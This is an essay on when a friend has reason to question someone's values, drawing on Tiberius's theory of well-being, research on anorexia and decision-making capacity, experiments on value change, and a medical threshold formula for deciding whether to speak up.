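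Her friend could try to refute each of these beliefs, but he would probably do better to stop after the first or second. When a person replaces each refuted belief with another, the value probably doesn't depend on any of them. It might also help to tell her what the editor said without adding that she should give up writing. If he starts by questioning her devotion to novels, she may hear the editor's opinion as part of an attack.

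He still has good reason to tell her, provided she would want to know. She could use the information to revise her next manuscript, find a better editor, or decide not to spend her savings on self-publishing the book. But he should not expect it to settle whether she ought to be writing, and he can ask her what she makes of it. If she says she has suspected it for years and wants to finish the book anyway, she has no false belief about her talent for him to correct. He may still think writing is bad for her, but he will need another reason.

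## Whether conflict with other values shows that a value is mistaken

Jane's friend may also question her values because the novels take time and money from her children and her health. He can worry about this without thinking that bad novels are worthless, because he is only comparing things that already matter to Jane. But nearly everyone cares about things that conflict, so he first has to work out what sort of conflict this is.

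### Competition and undermining

Tiberius describes Bob, whose main values are meaningful work and family life. Each takes time from the other, but Tiberius denies that her theory implies he would be better off giving one up. Since both matter to him, he may well get more fulfilment overall from a moderate amount of each. He would also gain less than he expected by giving one up, because people who work all the time often stop making progress, and his health and enjoyment would probably suffer. Bob's conflict gives a helper no reason to doubt either value. A friend could help him more by looking after the children on Thursdays than by questioning his values.

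Sometimes a change of method is enough to resolve a conflict between values. Evans, in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, retells the case of Diane, an artist with bipolar disorder who stopped taking lithium because it dulled her experience of colour. Her psychiatrist agreed that she could stay off it if a trusted friend watched for signs of hypomania (a milder form of mania) and prompted her to get short-term medication when they appeared. Evans considers the conflict fairly superficial because Diane wanted both to treat her symptoms and to make good paintings, and the compromise allowed for both.

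One value *undermines* the others when pursuing it destroys what they depend on. If a starving woman loses another kilo, she may lose the strength to study, see her friends or stay alive. Bob's values only compete when he works an extra hour and his family loses an hour with him. The difference is one of degree, and the same value can do either. If Jane writes on Sunday mornings and misses some of her son's football matches, her values are competing. If she has stopped buying her heart medicine in order to pay an editor, her writing is undermining everything she values, including her future novels.

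### Which value to doubt

Undermining is a better reason for concern than competition, but it still shows only that something must change, not which value is mistaken. If Jane's novels are bad for her family life, her family life is presumably also bad for her novels. There may be no mistaken value to find, because conflicting values, unlike contradictory beliefs, may both be worth holding.

Joe, whose evangelical church rejects his sexuality, shows how hard it can be to choose which value to doubt. He deeply values the church, but he may also want a satisfying romantic relationship. Tiberius admits that she favours another church for him because of her own beliefs about religions like his. A friend from his congregation might see the same conflict and urge him to give up on romance. Both would be appealing to something Joe cares about, and both could sincerely call this internal criticism.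 They would doubt different values because they disagree about religion and sex.

Tiberius points out that Joe may not care much about romantic relationships, in which case there is less conflict than his friend supposes. The friend's advice might also show him that she doesn't understand his religious identity at all, and he would then lose confidence in one of the few people he can talk to about the problem. Tiberius concludes that it is hard to know what to do for him, and she thinks her theory is better for explaining why.

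A friend can still use the theory to consider how much else in Joe's life depends on each value. If his closest friends and his sense of purpose all come from the church, he would lose far more than Sunday services by leaving. If years of loneliness have spoiled everything else he does, including prayer, staying single may harm him just as much. The friend can also consider whether either value could change without disappearing. A church that accepted gay members would let Joe keep his faith and look for a partner, if he could believe what it taught.

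The conflict may also come more from Joe's circumstances than from his values. Many people combine religious faith with a happy relationship, and Joe could do so more easily if his church had different rules. A friend who concludes that Joe values the wrong things is blaming him for a rule that other people made. The same is true for Bob if his employer insists on evening meetings.

### Dahlia's sacrifice

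Sometimes a person has already decided which of their conflicting values to put first. In her 2018 book, Tiberius gives the example of Dahlia, who devotes all her time and resources to fighting climate change and neglects everything else she values. Dahlia seems to be sacrificing her own well-being to a moral cause, and Tiberius says that she is if she gives up fulfilment over her whole life for what she values most at the moment.

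The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that the theory leaves room for self-sacrifice, which is supposed to be neither ignorant nor irrational. If Dahlia's own priorities determine what is good for her, and the climate is her highest priority, it is unclear that she is giving up her good at all. Perhaps she could not live with herself if she did any less, in which case the campaign may give her as fulfilling a life as she can have. If she is wrong about that, she has failed to take proper account of her other values, which seems to be just a mistake.

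One could reply that people need not always aim at their own well-being. Dahlia could accept that her life would contain more of what she values if she campaigned less, but still decide that the climate matters more than her own well-being. Her friend would then be wrong to tell her that she is making a mistake, even though the campaign is bad for her.

To find out whether a climate campaigner is making a mistake by sacrificing so much for her cause, a friend can ask whether she knows what she is giving up. She may not have noticed that her sister has stopped inviting her to things, or worked out what she will live on at seventy. He can also wait to see whether she accepts the sacrifice on an ordinary day as well as on the evening after a march. And he can ask whether the sacrifice does any good. If she is so tired that she keeps making errors in grant applications, he can tell her that more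 sleep would help her climate work too, without questioning the cause. If she has thought about all this and wants to carry on, the conflict gives him no further reason to think her wrong, although he can still tell her he misses her.

### Anorexia and changed values

Some people with anorexia nervosa also say that they know what they stand to lose and accept it. The disorder involves an intense fear of gaining weight and severe restriction of food, and it can be fatal. In a 2006 paper, Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and Raymond Fitzpatrick discussed their interviews with ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. The researchers wanted to know what might affect the patients' *decision-making capacity*, meaning the abilities a patient needs for a treatment decision to count as hers to make.

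The patients also took the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a structured interview about a treatment decision. It tests whether a patient understands the relevant information, appreciates that it applies to her, can reason with it and can express a choice. According to *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, the assessor looks at how the patient decides rather than what she decides.

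Takimoto (2022) notes in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* that the test showed no problems with the ten patients' capacity, although they had been severely ill. The interviews, however, revealed problems, including difficulties with thinking and changes in what the patients valued. Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, quote Tan's group as saying that patients reported a "devaluation of other aspects of life" and had made the illness part of their identity. Tan and her co-authors concluded that anorexia may compromise competence in ways that the usual legal approaches miss. Ten interviews can show that this happens, but they are too few to estimate how often.

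A later study of 70 patients suggests that doctors do notice something besides the four abilities. Takimoto reports that 48% of the patients whom clinicians judged to have diminished capacity passed the MacArthur test. The clinicians may have detected a real impairment that the test does not measure, or they may have been reacting to the patients' values.

Patients themselves can be unsure which value to doubt. Mulkerrin, Bamford and Serpell (2016) interviewed eight women for *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, and four of them had trouble saying what they valued. One, Laura, said that food and thinness got in the way of her great passion. She took this as a sign that she might not love it as much as she said, because otherwise she would surely be able to do it. A friend might have taken the same facts as a reason to doubt the value she placed on thinness instead.

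### The argument that some values are pathological

Tan and her colleagues suggested that some patients act on *pathological values*. Tarasenko-Struc, in *The Thin End of the Wedge?*, explains these as values that influence a patient's decision but are not properly her own, because a disorder causes them. If this is right, it solves the problem Joe presented, because a helper should doubt the value that comes from the illness. Many psychiatrists seem to think this way. In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% of those surveyed agreed that a refusal of treatment results from the anorexia and does not fully reflect what the patient truly wants. Patients sometimes come to agree, according to *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, a study of 29 young women by Tan, Stewart and colleagues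 (2010).

Tarasenko-Struc replies that a value can come from a disorder without being bad. For example, obsessive-compulsive disorder may lead someone to value cleanliness and rigour, and this need not stop her from making her own decisions. It can also be hard to say that anorexia made someone value thinness. Tarasenko-Struc describes E, a woman of 34 who has idolised her thin mother since adolescence. She has gradually given up tennis, travel and most of her relationships to be thin. When her doctor tells her she will die within a year without psychotherapy, she says she is willing to take the risk, because she can't imagine her life without anorexia. Thinness appealed to her before she was ill, and the illness may only have strengthened a value she would have lived by anyway.

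Harcarik and colleagues object that doctors who call a value pathological are judging its content, which they should not do. A Jehovah's Witness may also prefer death to treatment, and doctors accept that refusal. Evans adds that the word "pathological" comes from psychiatry, whose authority over such patients is itself in dispute. Some assessments may also be circular. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* mentions the criticism that assessors presume incapacity because the patient has anorexia.

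The main problem with a friend using the idea of pathological values is that it gives the person no reason she can check. If a friend tells E that her wish to be thin comes only from her illness, she can't show that he is wrong, because he will attribute her denial to the illness too. He does better to mention the tennis, since that is a reason she can check.

Takimoto's survey suggests that many specialists take pathological values into account anyway. Takimoto asked 53 doctors in Japan, 85 in the UK and 85 in the US about an imaginary patient with anorexia who refused treatment. In Japan, 23% of the doctors thought the patient lacked capacity, compared with 32% in the UK and 35% in the US, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the others thought the patient's capacity was diminished but not lost.

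In the UK and the US, 77% of the doctors who thought the patient lacked capacity considered the level of pathological values important when assessing capacity, against 57% of the other doctors. Attention to values may have led doctors to find incapacity, but some may have reached their verdict first and explained it afterwards. Among doctors who thought the patient retained capacity, only 7 of 41 in Japan would have respected the refusal, compared with 37 of 55 in the US.

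### The ability to value

Harcarik and colleagues propose adding *the ability to value* to the four standard abilities, as a criterion meant to be neutral about content. A patient with this ability has values and can access them, use them to reason about what to do, and act on the result.

Each part can fail separately. A severely depressed patient may not care what happens, and so have no values to decide by. Another patient may want treatment but be so frightened of needles that she loses touch with this wish whenever she has to decide. Harcarik and colleagues also describe a man with schizophrenia who agrees to a pacemaker when he talks to a reassuring senior cardiologist, but refuses each time a younger doctor tries to take him to the operating room. He decides by mood before he can weigh his reasons. One patient with anorexia longed to eat the melon her mother brought to the hospital,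 but her hands shook and she could not eat it.

A failure of this kind shows a lack of capacity only if it is substantial and results from a dysfunction of the mind or brain. Harcarik and colleagues add the second requirement to protect people whose values are merely unusual. By their standard, even someone who wants a surgeon to remove a healthy limb can have capacity if she has weighed her distress against losing the limb and can act on her conclusion.

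This proposal is a good guide to which value to doubt, at least for some patients. The patient with the melon had already decided she wanted to eat. Tarasenko-Struc describes a similar patient, J, a competitive swimmer who usually experiences anorexia as an alien force that threatens everything he cares about. A helper who questions J's pursuit of thinness is supporting J in a conflict he already feels.

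But E seems to have the ability to value. She knows what matters most to her, reasons from it and acts on it. Harcarik and colleagues could respond that only a long conversation would show whether she has this ability, and they reject any blanket verdict about people with anorexia. If she does have it, she passes a neutral test, and anyone who still thinks she is making a terrible mistake has to rely on a view about thinness and death.

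### When a value removes its own rivals

E's friend can question her on much weaker grounds than a doctor would need to force-feed her. He might ask whether she misses travelling. Suppose she says that she doesn't, and that she no longer much minds whether she lives. He then has no conflict among her values to point out, but that gives him little reason to feel reassured.

Gough (2025), in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, calls this the problem of tyrannical coherence. A desire to lose weight may begin as an ordinary choice and become so powerful that the person revises any belief or desire that clashes with it. Some patients who must face the conflict between losing weight and staying alive give up the wish to live. Their values then fit together, but only because they have given up whatever conflicted with losing weight. Gough proposes that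 a person decides autonomously only if she can resist the influence of any given emotion or desire on that decision.

This test makes no reference to thinness, so a helper can apply it without judging the content of a value. It may still apply to too many people. Tarasenko-Struc raises this worry about a related view, on which anorexia is a passion that takes over a person's thinking. Ambition and romantic love can do that too, and someone might be so devoted to football that he would rather die than lose a foot. His doctors could not justify operating against his will just because his devotion is extreme.

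Gough's idea is easier to defend as a guide to what a friend should ask about. Dahlia has also given up nearly everything for one value, but perhaps she took a month off from the campaign when her father was dying and then went back. That would suggest she can resist that value. It would be more worrying if she had stopped caring about each friend just when that friend asked for some of her time.

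### Experiments on showing people their inconsistencies

A helper who points out a conflict presumably hopes that the person will resolve it for the better. Some therapies encourage patients with anorexia to clarify their values, hoping they will see that thinness conflicts with their other values and stop pursuing it. Evans thinks this is far too optimistic about patients with severe and long-lasting anorexia, whose pursuit of thinness seems very hard to change. She also thinks it is manipulative for a clinician to steer the discussion towards one outcome while claiming to respect the patient's values. A friend has less power than a clinician, and can avoid much of this criticism by saying openly what he hopes for.

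Psychologists have tested what happens when people confront inconsistencies among their values, though the values were less entrenched than these. Around 1970 Milton Rokeach showed American students that others at their university ranked freedom first among 18 values and equality only eleventh. He suggested that such students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Many who saw this then ranked equality higher, and Rokeach still found an effect more than a year later.

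*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 later experiments. In one by Gregory Maio and colleagues, participants ranked their own values and then saw a ranking that supposedly came from their peers. The experimenters had invented it, and they put different values at the top for different groups. Participants compared the two rankings, read a short essay in favour of the top value and wrote about why their peers might hold it. Afterwards they gave that value more importance and the opposing value less. For example, people who saw concern for others at the top gave less importance to personal success, and people who saw success at the top gave less importance to concern for others.

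The direction of the change therefore depended on which ranking the experimenters chose to show. The participants had not discovered which of their values was mistaken, and some may have wanted to agree with their peers. Joe might shift just as easily in either direction, depending on which of his two friends spoke to him first.

How long such changes last is less clear, because only two of the 25 experiments included a follow-up weeks or months later. In one set of studies, people spent half an hour reading about the benefits of helping others, recalling times they had helped someone and writing an essay in favour of kindness. Their concern for others rose by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) and was still higher four weeks later. But the exercise mixed several kinds of persuasion, so it does not show how much of the change came from noticing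 an inconsistency.

Most of the participants were students, and most of the experiments tried to make people care more about others, which few people object to. These experiments give little idea of what would happen if someone tried to weaken Jane's attachment to novels. Even a neutral question might have some effect, since in one experiment people came to value concern for others more after listing reasons why it was or was not important to them. Russo and colleagues explain that people seldom have to defend such widely shared values and may have given little thought to the reasons for them. Jane has been defending her novels for decades, so she is unlikely to be moved as easily.

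Her friend should still be careful how he describes the conflict. If he tells her that the family has missed three holidays because of her novels, he implies that she should give up the novels. He could instead ask what she wants to do about the novels and the holidays, and she might decide to write less or to take cheaper holidays.

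## Whether instability or weak feeling shows that a value is poorly held

Asking Jane what she wants to do about her novels and the family holidays assumes that she has settled values to choose between. Her friend may doubt that she values writing very firmly, however much she sacrifices for it, if she gives it up every spring and goes back to it every autumn, or if she dreads her desk while insisting that nothing she does matters more.

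### Why values need to last

Tiberius thinks that people need their values to be fairly stable, because a person cannot fulfil a value that she has stopped caring about. Most of what people care about takes years, and someone who keeps changing her mind may never get far with anything. If Jane needs three years to write a novel but gives up on each one after a year, she will finish none of them, and she will not have had time to become good at anything else either.

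Tiberius adds that values can be too stable, and she offers no formula for the right amount of stability. Parenthood is her example of a profound change. Before they become parents, many people could live equally well with or without children. Afterwards, nearly all the best lives open to them are ones in which their children are healthy and happy. A new father who loses interest in sailing has not shown that he held his old values badly.

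Most people think their own values change. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, asked 124 British students how important various values had been to them in the past, were now and would be in future. Those who rated helpfulness and honesty alongside wealth and success thought that both kinds of value had grown more important and would continue to, although in practice one kind usually loses importance as the other gains it. Foad and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people reported more change over the past ten years than they predicted for the next ten. So Jane's friend should not put too much weight on her forecast in April that she has finished with novels for good, or on her forecast in October that she will never stop again.

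Some evidence links flexibility to a better life. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* of goal adjustment combined 17 samples totaling 31,326 people and found a correlation of .36 between flexibility in pursuing goals and satisfaction with life. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.) This does not show that flexibility makes people satisfied, since contented people may find it easier to let a goal go, but it counts against treating every change of mind as a weakness.

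A friend can learn more from the pattern of the changes than from their number. If Jane had moved from novels to memoirs, and then to helping other people write theirs, each change would have built on the last. Instead, she returns every year to where she started, which is a better reason for concern, but that doesn't show whether her mistake is writing or giving it up. If publishers tend to reject her in March, she may value writing all year and lose hope only when the rejections arrive. A friend who has watched this happen five times could point out the pattern, which she may not have noticed, and ask what she makes of it.

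### What happens when people look for their reasons

Jane might also waver because somebody has questioned her. A friend asks why creativity matters so much to her, she can't think of a good answer, and by the end of the evening she is less sure that it does. The friend may think he has shown that she had never held the value very securely.

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, give a reason to doubt that instability shows a value is poorly held. They proposed that values are like truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have few arguments ready to support them. In their first experiment, people changed particular values after analysing their reasons for them, which Maio and Olson had predicted would happen only if the values lacked such support. In the second, analysing reasons changed people's values only when the experimenters had not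 supplied supporting reasons. The third found the same effect across people who differed in a range of personal characteristics.

The third experiment also tested how well people's ratings of their values predicted their attitudes on related matters. Among people who tend to adjust their behaviour to suit those around them, the ratings they gave after analysing their reasons predicted these attitudes less well than the ratings they had given before. A helper who questions such a person may therefore end up knowing less about what that person values.

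If people do not base their values on arguments, the values may matter to them because of their strong feelings about them and their memories of having acted on them. Frost (2006) attributes this explanation to Maio and Olson in *The Use of Social Values*. Maio gives some support for it in *Values with Greg Maio*, an Opinion Science podcast interview. When his team asked people for both their reasons and their feelings about a value, the feelings were much more closely related to how important people said the value was. Asked why helpfulness mattered, people said that God wants us to help others, or that their families had taught them to. Some said that others might help them in return, and then became confused about which came first.

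Maio got the idea from William McGuire, who studied truisms in the 1960s. McGuire found that people agreed strongly that it is good to brush one's teeth every day, but quickly changed their minds after reading a few arguments against it. Maio later wrote a couple of pages attacking the value of equality and was surprised by how much they lowered people's ratings of it. He put the shift at roughly 30 to 50% from memory, and nobody checked whether it lasted.

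Preparation seems to protect people against such attacks. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) had some participants defend equality before reading a message that attacked it. One group thought of arguments for equality, and another refuted arguments against it. Both groups were less persuaded by the message than people who had prepared no defence.

Thinking about reasons can also lead people to act more on a value. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001), people who had thought about their reasons concerning equality then behaved in a more egalitarian way than people who had only been reminded of equality. The test was an exercise that sorts people into arbitrary groups. In a second experiment, people who had thought about their reasons concerning helpfulness were more helpful afterwards than people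 who had rated their good feelings about it. The example people think of also matters. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009), people shared out points more equally after thinking about a typical case of equality than after thinking about an unusual one.

Given these experiments, wavering under questioning is poor evidence that anything is wrong with a value. Brushing one's teeth is a good idea even for someone who can't defend it, and a person may be right to care about helping others without having needed an argument for it. The questioner may have caused the doubt he thinks he has found, and he could have made the person more committed by asking for an example instead.

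Jane has often defended her novels, but perhaps nobody has ever asked her why creativity is worth anything. If so, her friend could unsettle her core value of creativity more easily than her choice to pursue it by writing novels, even though he has much better grounds for doubting the novels.

The effects of looking for reasons can outlast the conversation. To test their idea that analysing the reasons for one's feelings could be disruptive, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Students who had first considered why they liked or disliked the posters tended to choose a different kind from the other students, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. A poster matters much less than a vocation, but looking for reasons had apparently led these students away from what they liked.

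People can still examine their values. If Jane hears good reasons for and against writing, thinks about them for some months and then loses interest, her friend learns much more from that change than from a hesitation over dinner. He can make the examination fairer by mentioning what he values in her writing as well as what worries him. If she falters when he asks, he can leave the subject alone for a while and see whether her doubts last without his prompting.

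### Incoherent values and later change

A helper might be able to detect a poorly held value without asking about it directly, by checking whether the person's values fit together. In *Value incoherence precedes value change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) studied 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 groups across six countries. Each person reported their values two to six times, at intervals of three months to two years.

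The study relies on Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. A child who cares a lot about independence, for example, will usually care less about conformity. Daniel and colleagues counted a child's values as more incoherent the further they departed from this kind of pattern. They compared each child separately with the pattern in Schwartz's theory and with the pattern typical of the child's own group.

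Children with less coherent values at the start changed their values more afterwards. Of the 88 correlations that Daniel and colleagues calculated, 80 were positive and too large to put down to chance. Departures from the group's own pattern correlated with later change at .29 to .40 on average, depending on how the researchers measured change. For departures from Schwartz's pattern, the averages were .15 to .20. Even a correlation of .40 accounts for only about 16% of the differences in how much the children changed, and one of .15 for about 2%.

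So incoherence is a modest sign that a young person's values will change, but not that they should. Daniel and colleagues say there is no evidence yet on whether this kind of incoherence goes with lower well-being, and they do not know why it precedes change. Children may feel uncomfortable when their values conflict, or they may absorb a more orderly set of values from the people around them. The second explanation would fit the stronger result for departures from the group's pattern, and it would mean that some children were becoming more like their peers. Careless answers could also contribute, since a child who ticked boxes at random would look incoherent the first time and seem to have changed by the next.

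The study has other limits. Most of the groups were Western, many children dropped out, and the main analyses could use only 63 to 74% of the relevant participants. It also included no adults, whose values usually change slowly, so a helper should be careful about applying it to a woman of sixty. At most, it gives a parent some reason to be patient with a fifteen-year-old who wants adventure and security equally, since her values may well shift within a year or two without anyone questioning them.

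### When judgment and feeling come apart

Jane's problem is different because she dreads her desk but never changes her opinion of writing. On Tiberius's theory, an appropriate value has to suit a person's emotions, so Jane's dread seems to be evidence that writing is not an appropriate value for her. But the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Tiberius gives two accounts of what a mismatch between a person's emotions and values means.

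On one account, a person's feelings show what she values. If Jane judges writing important but has little wish to do it and would hardly regret stopping, she may not value it, or may value it less than she thinks. On the other account, she does value writing, and her feelings just make it harder to succeed. Tiberius says that people achieve their aims better when their emotions, desires and judgments agree. A friend who accepted the first account might ask Jane whether she still cares about writing, while one who accepted the second might suggest working in a café with other people around.

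The reviewer tests the second account with a strong-willed ascetic whose feelings conflict with his way of life but who controls them well enough to live by his judgments. He might, for example, get up at four every morning to pray and fast, while longing for his bed and his breakfast. If feelings matter only because they help or hinder success, his life is going well, since he never gives in. Many people would find this hard to accept, because he spends his life fighting his own feelings. But if his life is going badly for that reason, emotional fulfilment seems to matter in its own right, and Tiberius's theory needs to include this.

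Tiberius has moved in that direction, and she and DeYoung later argued that well-being is best understood as the fulfilment of *psychologically integrated* values. The ascetic's values are not well integrated, so he would presumably be better off if he came to enjoy his mornings or found a gentler discipline. But this does not mean he has the wrong values. He may think the struggle is part of what makes the discipline worthwhile, and a friend who told him that his hunger proved he did not care about fasting would have misunderstood him.

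The reviewer's other case is a depressed person who values nothing, so her life cannot fall short of her own values. The reviewer suggests that her life goes badly because people have an emotional need to care about something, and hers is unmet. This is plausible, and it suggests that a helper should look at whether the person cares about anything else. If Jane feels nothing when she finishes a chapter, but is delighted by her grandchildren and furious about the local elections, the trouble probably has to do with writing. If she feels nothing about them either, she may be depressed, and her friend should encourage her to see a doctor. Barak's coldness towards Abby was a poor guide to what he would care about once he was well, and the same may be true of Jane's indifference to her chapters.

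A friend should also consider feelings other than pleasure. The parent of a newborn may find the night feeds tedious and exhausting, and still be terrified when the baby has a fever. Nobody would conclude that she does not value being a parent. So before Jane's friend takes her dread as a sign that she does not value writing, he could find out how she feels when something threatens it. If she were distraught after a computer fault destroyed her manuscript, she would clearly still care about it. If she felt only relief, even a month later, he would have good reason to ask whether she wants to start again.

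### Boredom as evidence about ends

Some feelings may show whether a goal is still worth pursuing, as well as whether a person values it. The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that people can learn from experience what is worth pursuing, much as they learn facts about the world. In "On Being Bored Out of Your Mind" (2004), he treats boredom and interest as signals about a person's ends. Losing interest in a project may be a sign that it is time to replace it, even if the person has made no mistake about the facts and the project conflicts with nothing else she wants.

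Millgram's view is useful to a helper who wants to avoid imposing his own standards, because the evidence comes from the person's own experience. It also suggests that some instability is healthy, since someone who never responded to boredom would continue projects that had nothing left to offer her. If Jane is bored by her novels, her friend has reason to wonder whether she has finished with them, without having to think that the years she spent on them were wasted.

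Boredom can have other causes, however. James Danckert, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, compares it to hunger in Nautilus' *Why the Do Nothing Challenge Doesn’t Do Much for You*. He thinks boredom suggests that something is wrong with a person's attention, sense of control or sense of meaning. Only a loss of meaning gives a friend much reason to doubt the value. Jane may be bored because the neighbours' building work keeps breaking her concentration, or because an agent has talked her into writing a sequel she never wanted. She could fix either problem and go on writing.

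Even when an activity has lost its meaning, the value behind it may be sound. If Jane is bored with writing the third volume of a family saga but stays up late writing a short story, her friend has reason to question the saga, but not the value she places on writing. One dull week is also too little to draw conclusions from, because nearly every long project has tedious stretches. A pianist, for example, may find scales boring but need to practice them to play the music she loves.

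### Goals that fit the person

Psychologists have studied more systematically how well people's feelings fit their aims. One theory Fabian adds to Tiberius's is self-discrepancy theory, which distinguishes the person someone would ideally like to be from the person they think they ought to be. People tend to feel sad when they fall short of the ideal, and anxious or guilty when they fall short of the obligation. Another theory concerns contingencies of self-worth, the things a person has to succeed at to think well of themselves.

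These theories suggest different explanations of Jane's dread. She may think she ought to write because her father gave up his own novel to support the family. Or she may love writing but feel worthless whenever a page goes badly. In the first case, her friend could gently question the obligation. In the second, he might help more by letting her know he would think just as well of her if she never published anything.

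Research on *self-concordant* goals addresses a similar question. *Establishing self-concordant goals* (Cao and Ma, 2024) defines these as goals that align closely with a person's own interests and values. Researchers usually measure self-concordance by asking people why they pursue a goal. For example, *Motivational and emotional determinants of health goal progress in inflammatory bowel disease* used two questions about motives such as fun and enjoyment, and two about motives such as avoiding shame, guilt or anxiety.

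According to *Improving disease management of patients with inflammatory bowel disease*, people whose goals are not self-concordant tend to be less happy even when they achieve them. Jane may be telling herself that the dread will be worth it once she has a publisher. But if she writes mainly to avoid feeling guilty, a book contract may make her less happy than she hopes. Her friend could ask how she felt the last time something went well.

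Cao and Ma surveyed 292 students and followed 98 of them over two further periods. Students who had explored alternatives before committing themselves, which psychologists call having an achieved identity, had the most self-concordant goals. The follow-up sample was small, and people with such goals may find it easier to settle on an identity. But the result fits the idea that trying things out and dropping them can be useful, at least for the young.

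What people say about a value's importance to them seems to reveal less. *Value fulfillment and well-being* (2023), which followed 184 people through a nine-day diary study, notes that ratings of importance usually correlate only weakly and inconsistently with well-being. Acting in line with one's values correlates with it more strongly. So when Jane insists that writing is the most important thing in her life, she may be sincere, but her friend still won't know whether it is doing her any good.

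Seeing a poor fit between a person and a goal once is not enough to conclude that the goal doesn't suit them, because the fit may vary. *Enhancing Congruence between Implicit Motives and Explicit Goal Commitments*, a randomised trial, compared the goals people said they were committed to with their implicit motives, which are needs they may not be aware of. People with a large overall mismatch at one time did not reliably have a large one when the researchers measured it again. If Jane's friend sees her miserable at her desk in November, he should see how she is in January before deciding that writing does not suit her.

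Guilt is also an unreliable sign that a goal is not really one's own. A father who values his daughter's company may go to her recital partly to avoid the guilt he would feel if he missed it, and that guilt shows that he cares. To find out whether Jane's guilt is like the father's, her friend could ask her to imagine that everyone who ever expected a novel from her had told her she didn't have to write it. If she would be glad to stop, she has probably been writing for them. If she would carry on, but slowly and without showing anyone, her friend has more reason to question the deadlines and the publishers than the writing.

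## Whether the threshold should rise with the stakes

Jane's friend has noticed several things that make him wonder about her writing, but none is conclusive. How much evidence he needs before he says something may depend on what is at stake. Suppose she has stopped buying her heart medicine to pay an editor. If her devotion to novels is a mistake, it could kill her, and a friend who waits until he is sure may wait too long. Suppose instead that she has recently lost her husband, and the novel is what gets her out of bed in the morning. If writing is good for her and her friend makes her doubt it, he could do a great deal of harm. The high stakes are a reason to speak on weak evidence in the first case and to wait for stronger evidence in the second.

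### A formula for the threshold

A little arithmetic makes the comparison clearer. Let *p* be the helper's probability that the value is poorly held, meaning that the person would be better off changing it. Let *B* be the net gain from questioning the value if it is poorly held, and *C* the cost of questioning it if it is sound. Saying nothing counts as zero. Questioning then brings an expected gain of *p* × *B* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the gain is larger than the loss when

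*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The formula comes from medicine, where Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer used it to work out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the net harm of treating a patient who does not have the disease. Multiplying the top and bottom by *H* gives *H*/(*B* + *H*), which is the same formula with a different letter. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* offers two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before they start chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic.

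The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Case | *B* | *C* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Both doubled | 20 | 10 | 0.33 |
| More to gain if the value is poorly held | 40 | 5 | 0.11 |
| More to lose if the value is sound | 10 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Starting point, but only a 0.1 chance that the person could change | 1 | 5 | 0.83 |

With the starting values of *B* and *C*, Jane's friend should ask about her writing if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that it is wrong for her. Doubling both values leaves that threshold unchanged, so knowing that a lot is at stake doesn't tell him whether to ask. If the heart medicine raises *B* to 40, he should ask even if he is 85% confident that her devotion to writing is sound. If her bereavement raises *C* to 20, he should wait until he is at least two-thirds sure that her devotion is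 unsound. *C* might also be high because she sees writing as part of who she is.

The last row adds Tiberius's condition that the person could change. If there is only one chance in ten that Jane would change, the expected gain falls from 10 to 1, and her friend needs to be 83% sure. A more detailed version of Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula has a similar term for how much of the harm the treatment prevents. Even 83% may be too low for Jane, because the calculation assumes that the conversation does no harm if her value is poorly held and she cannot change it. If the conversation would upset her as much in that case as having a sound value questioned, the average result of questioning a poorly held value would be 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5, or −3.5, so her friend should say nothing, however sure he is that she is making a mistake.

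Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients decide how much weight to give the harms of treatment, since some people mind a side effect much more than others do. Jane's friend should likewise weigh the harm to her as she would. If a week of self-doubt would be twice as bad for her as he supposes, *C* rises from 5 to 10 and the threshold from 0.33 to 0.5.

Their main warning is against counting the same thing twice. Suppose the friend's only reason to doubt the novels is that they have an even chance of leaving Jane poor. He puts *p* at 0.5 for that reason, but then also halves *B* because she may not end up poor. This raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.5, and he hesitates when he ought to speak. People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a frightening outcome as a likely one. If the friend is terrified that Jane will die in poverty, he may overestimate the chance of it without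 learning anything new about her finances.

The original formula applies when a doctor has no more tests to run. For Jane's friend, asking an open question is a test, so he can do it on weaker evidence than the formula suggests. This lower threshold does not apply to telling her to stop writing, which is more intrusive.

Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely. Even in medicine, where researchers can measure many of the benefits and harms, Djulbegovic and colleagues say that doctors have not used the formula widely, because its results seem implausibly far from the thresholds doctors follow in practice. For a friend, its main use is to show which facts should make him more or less ready to speak.

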